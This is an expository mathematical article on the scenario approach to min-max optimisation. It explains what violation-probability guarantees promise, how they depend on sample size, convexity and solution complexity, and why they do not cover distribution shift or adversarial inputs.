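# What probabilistic guarantees for solutions of min-max problems promise about new, shifted and adversarial inputs

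## What is a robust solution of a min-max problem, and what does a probabilistic guarantee say about it?

Solving a min-max problem means making the choice whose worst-case loss is smallest. The worst case may come from an opponent in a game or from the least favourable value of a quantity that nobody knows exactly. Engineers face such a problem when they tune a controller for a machine with imprecisely known parameters, as do programmers when they train an image classifier to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. A solution is robust if it meets its requirement in all the cases over which the maximum is taken. The mathematics comes from John von Neumann's 1928 theory of two-player games and the worst-case decision theory of the 1950s.

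Usually there are too many cases to check. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, start from the full problem

min over x of max over δ in Δ of ℓ(x, δ),

where x is the choice, δ the uncertain quantity, Δ the set of all values that δ may take, and ℓ the cost. Each δ puts one condition on x, and Δ commonly holds infinitely many of them. Even when ℓ is convex in x (shaped like a bowl, so that any local minimum is also the global one), such problems are often NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody has an efficient general method for them. The way out is to solve the problem for a finite sample of cases and then ask how the solution will do on a case outside the sample. A probabilistic guarantee answers with a bound on how often the solution will fail. What "fail" means depends on how one has written the problem, and four ways of writing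 it recur in the literature.

### Four forms of the problem

The scenario approach, which grew up in control engineering, keeps the maximum but takes it over N sampled cases, the scenarios δ₁, …, δ_N:

min over x of max over i = 1, …, N of ℓ(x, δᵢ).

Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, rewrite the min-max problem with one extra variable, a level h, and make h as small as possible while keeping ℓ(x, δᵢ) ≤ h for every scenario δᵢ. The solution is then a pair, a choice x\* and a level h\*, and it fails on a new case δ if ℓ(x\*, δ) > h\*. In the 2009 tutorial, for instance, Campi and colleagues designed a compensator that damps the noise in a system with four uncertain parameters. They drew 5,206 versions of the system and obtained h\* = 1.16 for the variance of the output. The compensator fails on any version of the system where this variance exceeds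 1.16.

Adversarial training has an average on the outside and the maximum inside it. Let a scenario be an input u with its correct label c, let x stand for the weights of a neural network, and let A be the perturbation set, the changes that an adversary may make to an input (often all changes smaller than some radius r). The training problem is

min over x of (1/N) Σᵢ max over a in A of ℓ(x, (uᵢ + a, cᵢ)).

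*A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, by Peng, Chen and Johansson, lists adversarial training among the prominent min-max problems of machine learning, citing a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues. The trained network fails on a new draw (u, c) if at least one change a in A makes it mislabel u + a, and the adversarial risk is the probability of such a draw. Because training minimizes an average loss, the network may do worse on some training examples in order to do better on the rest. A scenario solution, by contrast, has to respect its level h\* on every sampled case, and adversarial training returns no such level to certify.

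One can also let the opponent choose a whole probability distribution. In distributionally robust optimisation the problem reads

min over x of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(x, δ)],

where E_Q is the expected value when δ follows the distribution Q, and 𝒬, the ambiguity set, holds all the distributions that one wants to guard against. A common choice for 𝒬 is every distribution within a Wasserstein distance μ of the sample, that is, every distribution one can reach by moving the sample's probability mass an average distance of at most μ. (Duality, which a later section takes up, makes the inner maximum computable.) A single expensive draw is no failure in this setting, because the problem controls an average. The solution fails if its expected loss on new draws exceeds the value that the min-max problem returned, and that cannot happen as long as the true distribution lies in 𝒬. If ℓ is simply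 1 when the solution breaks a requirement and 0 when it does not, the expected loss is the probability of failure itself, and the optimal value caps that probability for every distribution in the set.

The last form is a game in which the rules themselves are uncertain. Peng and colleagues let δ determine which moves the minimising player may make, a set X_δ, and which moves the opponent may make, a set Y_δ. They solve

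min over x of max over y of f(x, y), with x in every sampled X_δᵢ and y in every sampled Y_δᵢ,

where f is the payoff. Failure here means that a new δ forbids x\* or y\*. It has nothing to do with the size of the payoff, and this is easy to miss. In their numerical example both players must pick a number whose absolute value lies between δ and 2δ, with δ somewhere between 1 and 1.5. With many scenarios the permitted range shrinks to about 1.5 to 2, and working through their payoff function gives a solution near x\* = 1.5, y\* = 2 (or the same pair with both signs reversed), with a payoff of about 36.6. Now let a new draw be δ = 1.4. Both moves are still legal, so there is no failure. But the opponent may now go up to 2.8, and by playing 2.5 raises the payoff to about 43.5. A bound on failure in this sense therefore places no ceiling on what the minimising player stands to lose.

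Each form requires someone to choose a criterion for what counts as acceptable, and this criterion can be separate from the one used to design the solution. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026) separates the two criteria within one problem.

### Two layers of probability

Suppose that new cases follow a probability distribution P. The violation probability V(x) is the probability that the choice x fails on one new draw from P. For a fixed x, V(x) is a fixed number, but computing it requires knowing P. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, stress the difference between accepting that some P exists and claiming to know it. Their theory requires only that P exists.

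The solution x\* depends on the sample, and a different sample would have given a different x\* with a different V. This brings in the other layer. A sample can be unrepresentative; as Campi and colleagues remark in the 2009 tutorial, one could even draw the same constraint N times over, and then there is no reason to expect anything of the solution elsewhere. So the guarantee has to allow for a set of bad samples and bound the probability of landing in it:

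P^N{ V(x\*) ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − β.

Here P^N is the probability over the N draws that make up the sample. The risk bound ε limits the probability that the solution fails on a new draw, and β limits the probability of getting a sample for which that bound does not hold. Machine-learning theorists call this guarantee "probably approximately correct", where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to β. *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) gives the strict definition, which requires that, for every ε and β, a single sample size suffices for every distribution P.

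A simulation can show both layers because whoever runs it knows P. In their 2021 review, Campi and colleagues took 100 artificial patients, each with a cheap measurement and the true severity of a disease, and fitted the narrowest straight band that contained all 100 points. Failure means that a new patient falls outside the band. They repeated this 1,000 times with fresh samples and computed the true V of each band. V averaged 3/101, or about 3%, and never exceeded 11%. The exact probability that a sample gives V above 11% is 7.73 × 10⁻⁴, so it is not surprising that none of the 1,000 samples did. When they used a quite different distribution of patients, the bands became much narrower, but V had the same distribution across samples.

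Neither ε nor β bounds the probability that the solution fails on a particular input. V is a frequency over draws, and the failures may all occur on one kind of input. Suppose a classifier gets every daytime photograph right and every night photograph wrong, and night photographs make up 4% of the draws. Then V is 0.04, so a bound of ε = 0.05 is true, but the classifier is certain to be wrong on any given night photograph. The confidence 1 − β is even less informative about a single input, because it describes the sampling procedure over many hypothetical repetitions. Once the sample is drawn, V(x\*) either is below ε or is not. Before the sample and the new case are drawn, the overall probability of failure is at most ε + β, but this is still an average over inputs.

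### The largest of N costs

The simplest example involves no optimisation. We fix a choice x, observe its cost on N scenarios, and use the largest observed cost as the threshold h. A new scenario counts as a failure if its cost exceeds h. We want to know how large N must be for failure to be unlikely.

Assume that the costs have a continuous distribution. Then there is a level q that a new cost exceeds with probability exactly ε. If h is at least q, new costs exceed h with probability at most ε, and all is well. V is greater than ε only if h fell below q, and since h is the largest of the N costs, this requires every one of them to have fallen below q. Each does so with probability 1 − ε, and the draws are independent, so

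P^N{ V > ε } = (1 − ε)^N.

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most β gives N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶ the quotient is 269.3, so 270 observations are enough. This calculation assumes only that the distribution is continuous.

Tightening ε increases the required N much faster than tightening β. Squaring β, to one in a trillion, only doubles N, to 539. Making ε ten times stricter, 0.005 instead of 0.05, takes about ten times the data, 2,757 observations. People who use these bounds therefore set β extremely low and argue only about ε. The bound is also cautious for a typical sample. Averaged over all samples, V in this example is 1/(N + 1), which for N = 270 is under 0.4%, far below the certified 5%. The certified value is higher because it also has to cover unlucky samples.

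The formula is older than the scenario approach. In *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008, first submitted in 1997), Chen and Zhou credit it to Khargonekar and Tikku and, independently, to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene. Tempo and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, used explicit bounds on the number of samples to study control systems under bounded uncertainty. Those results showed that such an N is sufficient. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) adds that it is also necessary whenever a level like q exists. Chen and Zhou dealt with distributions that have jumps, where q may not exist. The equality then becomes an upper bound of (1 − ε)^N, so the 270 observations still suffice but may be more than one needs. If the cost is the same in every case, for example, one observation is enough.

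The argument above no longer holds once the sample is also used to pick x. Every candidate x has its own largest cost, and the optimiser picks the candidate whose largest cost is lowest in the sample, which is partly luck. For a single threshold and 100 scenarios, the probability that V exceeds 11% is 0.89¹⁰⁰, roughly 9 in a million. For the band around the patients, where three numbers had to be fitted, it was 7.73 × 10⁻⁴, almost ninety times as much. The general scenario theorem, covered in the next section, quantifies exactly how the freedom to choose x affects this probability.

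### What independence contributes

The guarantee assumes that the scenarios are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw carries information about another and every draw comes from the same P. The new case must also come from P. In the threshold example, independence lets us multiply the N probabilities, each of which is 1 − ε because the draws are identically distributed.

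The guarantee can be badly wrong if the costs are not independent. Suppose the 270 costs come from 27 machines, with ten practically identical readings from each. There are then in effect only 27 independent observations, and the probability that V exceeds 5% is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, instead of the one in a million that the formula gives. If all 270 readings are copies of one, the probability is 95%.

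How safe the independence assumption is depends on where the scenarios come from. In the compensator example, a computer drew them uniformly from a square of parameter values, so they were independent by construction. But the ε of 1% then refers to 1% of that square, and real machines may not be spread evenly over it. Observed data do come from the real P, but the draws may depend on each other. In their 2021 review, Campi and colleagues call the assumption limiting and suggest working with forecast errors instead of the raw series, or cutting a long record into episodes at points where the process starts afresh. They also point to versions of the theory for weakly dependent data. Some assumption of this kind is still necessary, because without one, no number of past observations tells us anything about a future case.

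### Four kinds of new input

The guarantee covers only one kind of new input, a fresh draw from P. A controller or classifier in use will also receive other kinds, and the threshold example shows how differently they behave. Suppose the costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the largest of 270 is h = 0.996. A fresh draw then fails with probability 0.4%.

Suppose an adversary can see each draw and add up to 0.1 to it. The result is a perturbed draw, in which chance picks the starting point and the adversary moves it within A. The adversary can now push every cost above 0.896 over the threshold, so the adversarial risk is 10.4%. If the costs had been spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, V would have had the same distribution across samples and the same N would have given the same certificate, but the adversary could have made every draw fail. A bound on V alone therefore gives no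 information about adversarial risk, which depends on how much probability lies close to the threshold.

Under distribution shift, inputs come from another distribution P′, but nobody tampers with them individually. If the new costs lie between 1 and 2, the solution always fails, and no sample from P could have shown this in advance. Most real shifts are milder. Campi and colleagues mention investment returns, whose distribution is stable only for a limited time, and decisions based on data gathered under one set of conditions but applied under another. Any guarantee for such cases needs a limit on how far P′ may lie from P, and that limit has to come from outside the sample.

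A probabilistic guarantee does not protect against an adversary who can submit any input, because the input is no longer drawn at random. Costs between 0.996 and 1 occur in only 0.4% of draws from P, but such an adversary will choose an input with one of these costs every time. Lowering ε does not help unless the set of failing inputs is empty, and showing that it is empty requires finding the maximum over all of Δ, the problem that sampling was meant to avoid. The 2021 review treats malicious inputs as a case of changing distributions and leaves them as an open problem for the scenario approach. That classification is reasonable if the adversary has limited influence over the distribution, but much less so if the adversary can choose the input directly.

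## How does a sample certify a worst-case solution of a convex problem?

For a single threshold, the probability of a bad sample was (1 − ε)^N. The bound is weaker when the sample also picks x, and for convex problems, how much weaker depends only on the number of variables in x. Calafiore and Campi (2004) did early work on such guarantees in *Uncertain convex programs*, and Campi and Garatti found the sharp form in 2008.

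### A level above every sampled cost

Suppose that x consists of d variables and that the cost ℓ(x, δ) is convex in x for every δ. Written with the level h, the sampled min-max problem is

minimise h, subject to ℓ(x, δᵢ) ≤ h for i = 1, …, N.

The problem now has d + 1 unknowns, the d variables of x and the level h. When d = 1, we can draw each scenario as a bowl-shaped curve over the x-axis and look for the lowest point that lies on or above all the curves. Only a few curves touch that point, and we could erase most of the others without moving it.

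At most d + 1 scenarios are needed to fix the solution. This follows from Helly's theorem, which concerns finitely many convex sets in d-dimensional space: if every d + 1 of them have a point in common, then all of them do. Suppose that every group of d + 1 scenarios, taken alone, allowed a level lower than h\*. There are finitely many groups, so let t be the highest of these lower levels. For each scenario, the choices x whose cost is at most t form a convex set, and any d + 1 of these sets share a point. By Helly's theorem all N of them share a point, so some x keeps every sampled cost at or below t. Since t is less than h\*, this contradicts h\* being the lowest possible level for all N scenarios. So the lowest possible level for some group of d + 1 scenarios is already h\*. If every such problem has a unique solution, the group also gives the same x\*. In the terminology used here, the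 complexity of the solution is at most d + 1.

### The average violation

This count alone gives a bound on the mean of V. Draw N + 1 scenarios, set one aside and solve the problem with the other N. If the scenario that we set aside costs no more than h\*, adding it back changes nothing, because (x\*, h\*) still meets every constraint and an extra constraint cannot lower the minimum. If it costs more than h\*, the solution has to change. The scenario we set aside therefore fails exactly when it is one of those whose removal from the full set of N + 1 alters the solution. There are at most d + 1 of these. Since the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, each of the N + 1 scenarios is equally likely to be the one we set aside. It follows that

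mean of V ≤ (d + 1)/(N + 1).

*On the expected probability of constraint violation in sampled convex programs* (2009) uses a counting argument to derive an exact expression for this mean. If x has as many variables as there are scenarios, the bound is 1 and gives no information.

By itself, the bound on the mean implies only that an unlucky sample, one for which V exceeds ε, occurs with probability at most (d + 1)/((N + 1)ε), which is usually far too pessimistic.

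### The midrange

The smallest example in which the sample really does choose x is to find the number x whose largest distance to the observed numbers δ₁, …, δ_N is as small as possible:

min over x of max over i of |x − δᵢ|.

The solution is the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations, and h\* is half the distance between them. These two scenarios determine both values, in line with d + 1 = 2. A new draw fails if it lies below the smallest observation or above the largest, so V is the probability of this under P.

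Assume that P is continuous. We can then replace each observation by the probability of drawing something smaller, which turns the sample into N independent points spread uniformly between 0 and 1. These points cut the unit interval into N + 1 gaps. All the gaps have the same distribution, and so do all pairs of them. V is the sum of the first gap and the last, so it has the same distribution as the sum of the first two gaps, which is simply the position of the second-smallest point. That position exceeds ε if at most one of the N points falls below ε. Hence

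P^N{ V > ε } = (1 − ε)^N + Nε(1 − ε)^(N−1).

With N = 100, the mean of V is 2/101, just under 2%, and the probability that V exceeds 5% is 3.7%. The bound on the mean alone would only show that this probability is at most 39.6%. For a single threshold, the probability is 0.6%. Reducing the probability that V exceeds 5% to one in a million takes 326 observations, compared with 270 for a single threshold. These figures hold for every continuous P, even one with tails so heavy that it has no mean.

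### The theorem and its conditions

The same pattern holds in general. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

P^N{ V(x\*) > ε } ≤ Σ from i = 0 to d of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i scenarios out of N. (Their formula stops at d − 1 because their d already includes the level h.) The right-hand side is the probability that an event of probability ε happens at most d times in N independent trials. With d = 0 it reduces to the formula for the single threshold, and with d = 1 to the one for the midrange.

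The bound is an equality for what Campi and Garatti call fully supported problems, in which, with probability 1, there are exactly d + 1 scenarios whose individual removal would change the solution. A sketch of the proof starts by grouping all possible samples by which k = d + 1 scenarios determine the solution. There are C(N, k) groups, and by symmetry each has probability 1/C(N, k). A sample belongs to the group of the first k scenarios, for example, if the solution they produce satisfies the constraints of the remaining N − k. If that solution has violation probability v, this happens with probability (1 − v)^(N−k). The average of this quantity over v must therefore equal 1/C(N, k) for every N ≥ k. The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is the one in which v is at most t with probability tᵏ. Substituting it into the calculation for N scenarios and keeping only the cases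 with v > ε gives the sum above. The argument uses no other property of the problem, so for given d and N, all fully supported problems share one distribution of V.

The straight band from the previous section is fully supported. It has a slope, an intercept and a half-width, so d + 1 = 3. Campi and Garatti calculate that a band fitted to 1,650 points misses at most 1% of the distribution, with a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵. An earlier bound would have given a meaningless "confidence" of −47.4. Finding the smallest disc around the points also involves three unknowns, but the equality no longer holds, because two points far apart, with all the others near the middle between them, determine the disc without a third. The same 1 − 10⁻⁵ is then a lower bound on the confidence. Garatti and Campi observe that problems in practice are often of this kind. The next section covers bounds that exploit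 this difference by using the observed complexity.

To find the sample size one can solve the formula numerically for N. With nine variables in x, plus the level, and β = 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti get 581 scenarios for ε = 5% and 2,942 for ε = 1%; the earlier bound required 1,344 and 8,675. There is also an explicit formula, which is a little cautious:

N ≥ (1/ε) · ( d + ln(1/β) + √(2d · ln(1/β)) ).

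For nine variables, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives a sample size of 3,491, about a fifth more than necessary. Lowering β to 10⁻¹⁰ raises this to 5,239. The sample size grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

The theorem requires independent draws from one distribution and convexity in x. It also assumes that the sampled problem has exactly one solution and that the choices allowed by any finite set of scenarios form a region with a non-empty interior. Campi and Garatti relax the assumption of exactly one solution. If there are several, the bound still holds for the one closest to the origin. If there may be none, the formula bounds the probability that a solution exists and has V above ε. The theorem places no condition on how the cost depends on δ or on how many dimensions δ has, so the required N is the same whether δ is a single number or a weather map. This generality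 makes the theorem attractive, but it also means that V carries no information about anything one would measure in the space of the δ's, as the rest of this section shows.

### Reading off the other cost levels

Each scenario in the sampled problem has a cost at the solution x\*, and most of these costs lie below h\*. The risk of a cost level is the probability that a new draw has a higher cost at x\*. In *Scenario Min-Max Optimization and the Risk of Empirical Costs*, Carè, Garatti and Campi (2015) found the joint distribution of the risks of all these costs.

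Let R_k be the risk of the k-th highest of the N costs at x\*. By the theorem, the risks R_{d+1}, …, R_N jointly follow an ordered Dirichlet distribution, whatever P is. This is the joint distribution of the (d + 1)-th to N-th smallest of N independent uniform points on the unit interval. R_k therefore has mean k/(N + 1), and the probability that it exceeds ε is the same binomial sum as before, now with upper limit k − 1.

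The midrange shows where this comes from. Once the two outermost observations are fixed, the other N − 2 are independent draws from the part of P between them. The third-largest distance is therefore a single threshold of the earlier kind, set by the largest of N − 2 costs. A new draw can exceed it by falling outside the range, which has an average probability of 2/(N + 1), or by falling inside the range but beyond the threshold, which adds 1/(N + 1) on average.

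This result is exact only if the sampled problem has a unique solution and no single cost value has positive probability. If some cost value does have positive probability, the Dirichlet formula still gives valid upper limits on the risks. The result is also exact for problems that are not fully supported. For example, when only two points determine the disc, the distribution of V is not known exactly, but the distribution of the risk of the third-largest distance is.

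*Randomized min-max optimization* (2011), a conference paper by the same three researchers, fits a regression with ten coefficients to 3,000 data points, choosing the coefficients that minimise the largest absolute prediction error. The table below gives three of the resulting levels. Its last column, k/3,001, follows from the formula for the average.

| Position of the error among the 3,000 | Error | Certified upper limit on the risk | Average risk at this position |
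|---|---|---|---|
| 11th (equal to the largest) | 5.55 | 1.09% | 0.4% |
| 63rd | 4.00 | 4% | 2.1% |
| 229th | 3.01 | 10% | 7.6% |

A user can conclude that a new error will stay below 5.55 in about 99% of cases, below 4 in 96% and below 3.01 in 90%. These statements and those for the other 2,987 levels all hold simultaneously with a confidence of 99.97%. Adding up the failure probabilities of the individual statements would have given a confidence of only 99%. The joint distribution gives a higher confidence because the risks are strongly dependent, so when the statement for one level fails, those for neighbouring levels tend to fail too. These guarantees require no separate test data.

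The list is useful because h\* is often a poor summary. If a handful of scenarios reach 5.55 and the rest stay below 3, the solution is better than its worst case suggests. But the list ends at 5.55, and the theorem bounds only the fraction of draws that may exceed that value, at roughly 1%.

### How bad a failure can be

Suppose, in the midrange example with N = 100, that 99% of the draws lie between 0 and 1 and the remaining 1% between 1,000 and 1,001. In 37% of samples, none of the large numbers appears. The solution is then close to x\* = 0.5 with a level of about 0.5, and V is around 3%, which is not unusual for 100 scenarios. Yet in a third of the failures, the distance from x\* to the new draw is about 1,000, two thousand times the reported level. The distribution of V over samples would be the same if the 1% were near 10 or near a million, because it is the same for every continuous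 P.

*Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* separates the probability of a violation from its degree and derives an upper bound on the degree. Any such bound needs information beyond the sample, such as a limit on how quickly the cost can change with δ, because the sample alone does not limit how far the cost rises in unsampled cases.

### How far the sampled optimum lies below the true worst case

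The sampled problem takes its maximum over fewer cases than the full min-max problem, which takes it over all of Δ. For every x, the sampled maximum is therefore at most the full maximum, so h\* never exceeds the true optimal value. The reported worst case is either correct or too optimistic. Wang and Jungers (2022) point out in *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* that the violation theorems alone do not bound how far h\* can fall below the true value.

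The sampled optimum can be far below the true optimal value even in a problem that looks simple. In *Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case*, Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar (2019) let x be a number between 0 and 1 and δ a point in an n-dimensional cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. The cost is xs − s², where s is the largest absolute value among the coordinates of δ. This cost is convex in x and lies between −1 and 1, and the true optimal value is 0, reached at x = 0. The three researchers drew scenarios uniformly from the cube and averaged the error over 25 samples. With n = 20 and a million scenarios, the sampled optimum was 0.25 too low, and with n = 50 it was about 0.5 too low.

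The first figure is easy to check. At x = 0 the cost is −s², so the worst case is the centre of the cube, where s = 0. A random point has all 20 coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5 with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Among a million draws, the one closest to the centre will have s of about 0.5 and a cost of about −0.25. To come within 0.1 of the true value, we would need a draw with s below 0.316, which takes on the order of ten billion draws.

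The violation guarantee is excellent in every case, since the bound on the mean implies that on average fewer than two new draws in a million exceed the reported level. The choice x\* = 0 is also exactly right. Only the reported value is wrong, because the worst cases occupy a region that random draws hardly ever reach. Assif P. K. and colleagues attribute this to the concentration of independent draws in high dimensions, where they cluster in thin regions and leave the rest of the space unexplored. The error was even larger when they drew δ from a Gaussian distribution over the whole space, reaching 0.45 with n = 20 and about 1.3 with n = 50, again with a million scenarios. A user who accepts P as the measure of likelihood can ignore a region with a probability of one in a million, but an opponent who can choose δ will pick it from that region.

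### When the shortfall never closes

The sampled optimum does not always approach the true value as N grows. Convergence requires P to give some probability to every region of Δ, since sampling cannot find a worst case in a region where it never draws. Even then, convergence can fail if x may be any real number. In an example by Assif P. K. and colleagues, δ is Gaussian, and the cost is −1 if x lies more than 1 below δ, 0 if x lies above δ, and rises from −1 to 0 in between. For any finite sample, we can choose x low enough that every sampled cost is −1, so the sampled optimum is −1 for every N. But for every x, there are lower values of δ that make the cost 0, so the true value is 0.

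That cost is not convex in x, but the mechanism is general. Let p(η) be the smallest probability, over all choices of x, that a new draw costs more than the true optimal value minus η. If p(η) is 0 for some η > 0, the probability of exceeding that threshold can be made as small as one likes by choosing x. Assif P. K. and colleagues prove that the sampled optimum then fails to converge to the true optimal value with probability 1. This failure cannot occur if x is confined to a closed and bounded set and the cost satisfies a mild continuity condition. For convex costs on an unbounded set, they cite a result that guarantees convergence if, with positive probability, a finite sample is enough to make the worst sampled cost grow without limit as x goes to infinity.

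The same p(η) governs the speed of convergence. For a broad class of nonconvex problems, Assif P. K. and colleagues show that the probability of a shortfall of η or more is at most

K(η/4) · exp(−N · p(η/4)),

where K(η/4) is the number of representative choices needed so that every choice x has costs within η/4 of one of them for all δ. The proof replaces the infinitely many choices by these K representatives, bounds the probability that one of them looks too good on all N scenarios, and adds up. Unlike guarantees that depend on the observed complexity, this one is available before any data arrive. In high dimensions, however, it is of little practical use. If the cost is a combination of waves in δ with frequencies of up to 1 in each of 20 directions, the formula for K involves a dimension of 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, and the required N is larger than that. In the cube example p(η) is η¹⁰,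 so an accuracy of 0.1 makes the exponent N · 0.025¹⁰, and N would have to exceed 10¹⁶ before the exponential even began to fall.

### Conditions that do bound the value

A small V does imply a small shortfall if near-worst cases are common enough. Suppose that, for every choice x, more than a fraction ε of the draws have a cost within η of x's worst-case cost. If V(x\*) ≤ ε, at most a fraction ε of the draws cost more than h\*. Some of the near-worst cases for x\* must therefore cost h\* or less, so the true worst-case cost of x\* is at most h\* + η. The true optimal value is no higher than this worst-case cost, so it is also at most h\* + η.

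This argument passes through V. Wang and Jungers, in *On objective function value performance of the scenario approach under regularity conditions*, avoid the detour. They assume that the sets of possible x and δ are closed and bounded, that the cost is convex in x and that it changes by at most L times the distance when δ moves. They also require that P leaves no part of Δ nearly empty: every ball of radius ρ around a point of Δ must have a probability of at least φ(ρ), for some known increasing function φ. Then

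true optimal value ≤ h\* + L·ρ, with confidence at least 1 − (d + 1)(1 − φ(ρ))^N.

The proof applies Helly's theorem again, this time to the full problem. Although Δ is infinite, some d + 1 cases in it are enough to determine the optimal value. If the sample contains a draw within ρ of each of these cases, the sampled optimum is at most Lρ too low. The ball of radius ρ around a given case receives no draw with probability at most (1 − φ(ρ))^N, so the probability that at least one of the d + 1 balls receives no draw is at most (d + 1)(1 − φ(ρ))^N. We don't need to know where these cases are, and the sampled problem doesn't need a unique solution, which the theorem on V requires in its basic form.

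For the midrange with δ uniform between 0 and 1, the two decisive cases are 0 and 1, L is 1 and φ(ρ) is ρ. With N = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the true value of 0.5 is at most h\* + 0.05 with a confidence of 98.8%. An earlier method based on V gives 96.3% for the same bound. Both figures are cautious, because the shortfall here is exactly V/2 and, by the formula for the midrange, exceeds 0.05 in only 0.03% of samples.

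Wang and Jungers also apply the bound to an antenna with five elements, whose weights have to reproduce a target radiation pattern at every angle between 0 and 90 degrees. With 500 randomly drawn angles, the largest sampled deviation from the target was 0.0806. Weights computed from a sample can differ dramatically from the optimal ones, but the deviation is easier to bound. With six unknowns, including the level, and balls that have a probability of 2% (a radius of about 0.031 radians), the best achievable worst-case deviation is at most 0.0806 + 0.031·L with a confidence of 99.97%. Here L can be the steepness of the deviation at the computed weights, which the user can calculate.

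An angle is one-dimensional, so 500 draws cover its range densely. In the 20-dimensional cube, a ball of radius ρ, measured by the largest coordinate, has a probability of at most ρ²⁰. The cost changes by up to twice the distance, so certifying an error of 0.25 requires ρ = 0.125, and a ball of that radius has a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁸. Wang and Jungers' theorem applies to this problem, but certifying the accuracy that the experiment achieved with a million scenarios would require about 10¹⁸.

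## What is left of the guarantee when the problem is nonconvex or both players' options are uncertain?

In a convex problem with d variables, at most d + 1 scenarios determine the solution, and the theorem on V relies on this limit. Without convexity, the limit no longer holds. One can still state a guarantee, but only after solving the problem and counting the scenarios the solution depends on.

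### Complexity without a cap

Suppose we want the smallest number x that is at least 0, and each scenario forbids one stretch of the line. If six scenarios forbid the stretches from 0 up to 1, from 1 up to 2, and so on up to 6, the best permitted choice is x = 6. Dropping any one of them makes a smaller x available. The solution therefore depends on all six scenarios, even though x is a single variable, and with more stretches it could depend on sixty. Helly's theorem does not apply, because removing a stretch from the middle of a line leaves a set that is not convex. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) gives a similar example, also with six constraints.

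If we add a seventh scenario that forbids everything from 2.5 up to 4.5, the solution is still 6, but we can discard either the new scenario or the one that forbids 3 to 4. Two different groups of six scenarios then give the same solution, which specialists call degeneracy. Overlapping forbidden ranges are enough to cause it here, whereas in convex problems it takes a coincidence, such as three boundaries meeting in one point. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) lists degeneracy among three reasons why researchers long considered the scenario approach inapplicable to nonconvex problems. The others are the missing cap and the difficulty of finding the optimal solution. Some earlier work derived caps for problems that mix whole-number and continuous variables, but Campi and colleagues note that these caps are very large.

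The complexity of the solution is still informative about V even when the complexity has no known upper bound in advance. The earlier argument that sets aside one of N + 1 scenarios doesn't require convexity, as long as the solution changes exactly when a new scenario rules it out. It shows that the mean of V is at most the mean complexity for N + 1 scenarios, divided by N + 1.

Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, illustrate the connection with the smallest convex region that contains all the sampled points. Failure means that a new point falls outside the region. The solution depends on the region's corners. If the points are spread evenly over a disc, the average number of corners grows only like the cube root of N, and V shrinks quickly. If they all lie on a circle, every sampled point is a corner and every new point falls outside. The region contains the whole sample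 in both cases, so the two cases differ in complexity but not in fit to the sample.

### A bound for any solution that fits the sample

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi turned this observation into a guarantee with very few conditions. A fixed rule has to turn every sample into a choice that meets the requirement on all the sampled scenarios. Suppose that k of the N scenarios, kept alone, lead the rule to the same choice x\*. Then

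P^N{ V(x\*) ≤ ε(k) } ≥ 1 − β, with ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N · C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)) for k < N,

and ε(N) = 1. The allowed risk now depends on k, which one observes after solving, and no longer on the number of variables.

For any fixed group of k scenarios, the choice that the rule makes from them is independent of the other N − k scenarios. If the violation probability of this choice exceeds ε(k), the other scenarios all fit it with probability at most (1 − ε(k))^(N−k). There are C(N, k) such groups, so the probability that any of them produces a choice that exceeds ε(k) yet fits all the other scenarios is at most C(N, k)(1 − ε(k))^(N−k). The formula sets this bound equal to β/N for every k from 0 to N − 1, so the bounds add up to β.

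The argument does not use optimality, so the guarantee also covers the suboptimal solutions where algorithms for nonconvex problems often stop, as long as those solutions satisfy every sampled constraint. To find k, Campi and colleagues go through the scenarios one at a time, solve the problem again without each one, and discard it for good if the solution stays the same. This takes N further runs and may not leave the smallest possible group, but a larger group still gives a valid, though weaker, bound. With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, a group of 6 gives ε = 5.4% and a group of 11 gives 7.7%.

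However, a user cannot choose N beforehand to reach a target risk. A user who draws 1,000 scenarios may find that the solution depends on 300 of them, and must then accept the weaker guarantee or collect more data. The theorem also does not reproduce the exact convex result as a special case. For a single threshold, which always has complexity 1, the exact bound with N = 100 and β = 0.01 is 0.045, whereas the formula above gives 0.130.

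### What the consistency property adds

Garatti and Campi proved a tighter theorem in 2025, which Peng and colleagues restate and build on. It requires the rule to be consistent, which involves three conditions. The order of the scenarios must not affect the solution. If the current solution satisfies all the new scenarios, adding them to the sample must leave it unchanged. If it violates any of them, adding them must change the solution.

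Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, gives an elementary argument that shows where the improvement comes from. Pick k of the N scenarios and consider the event that they determine the solution while its V exceeds ε. Take any m scenarios that include these k. If the k scenarios determine the solution for all N, consistency implies that they also determine it for the m. By symmetry, every group of k among the m is equally likely to be the determining one (a tie-break picks one group if several qualify), so this has a probability of at most 1/C(m, k). The remaining N − m scenarios must all fit the solution, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−m). Counting all the groups, the probability that the solution has complexity k and V exceeds ε is at most

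C(N, k)/C(m, k) · (1 − ε)^(N−m), for any m from k to N.

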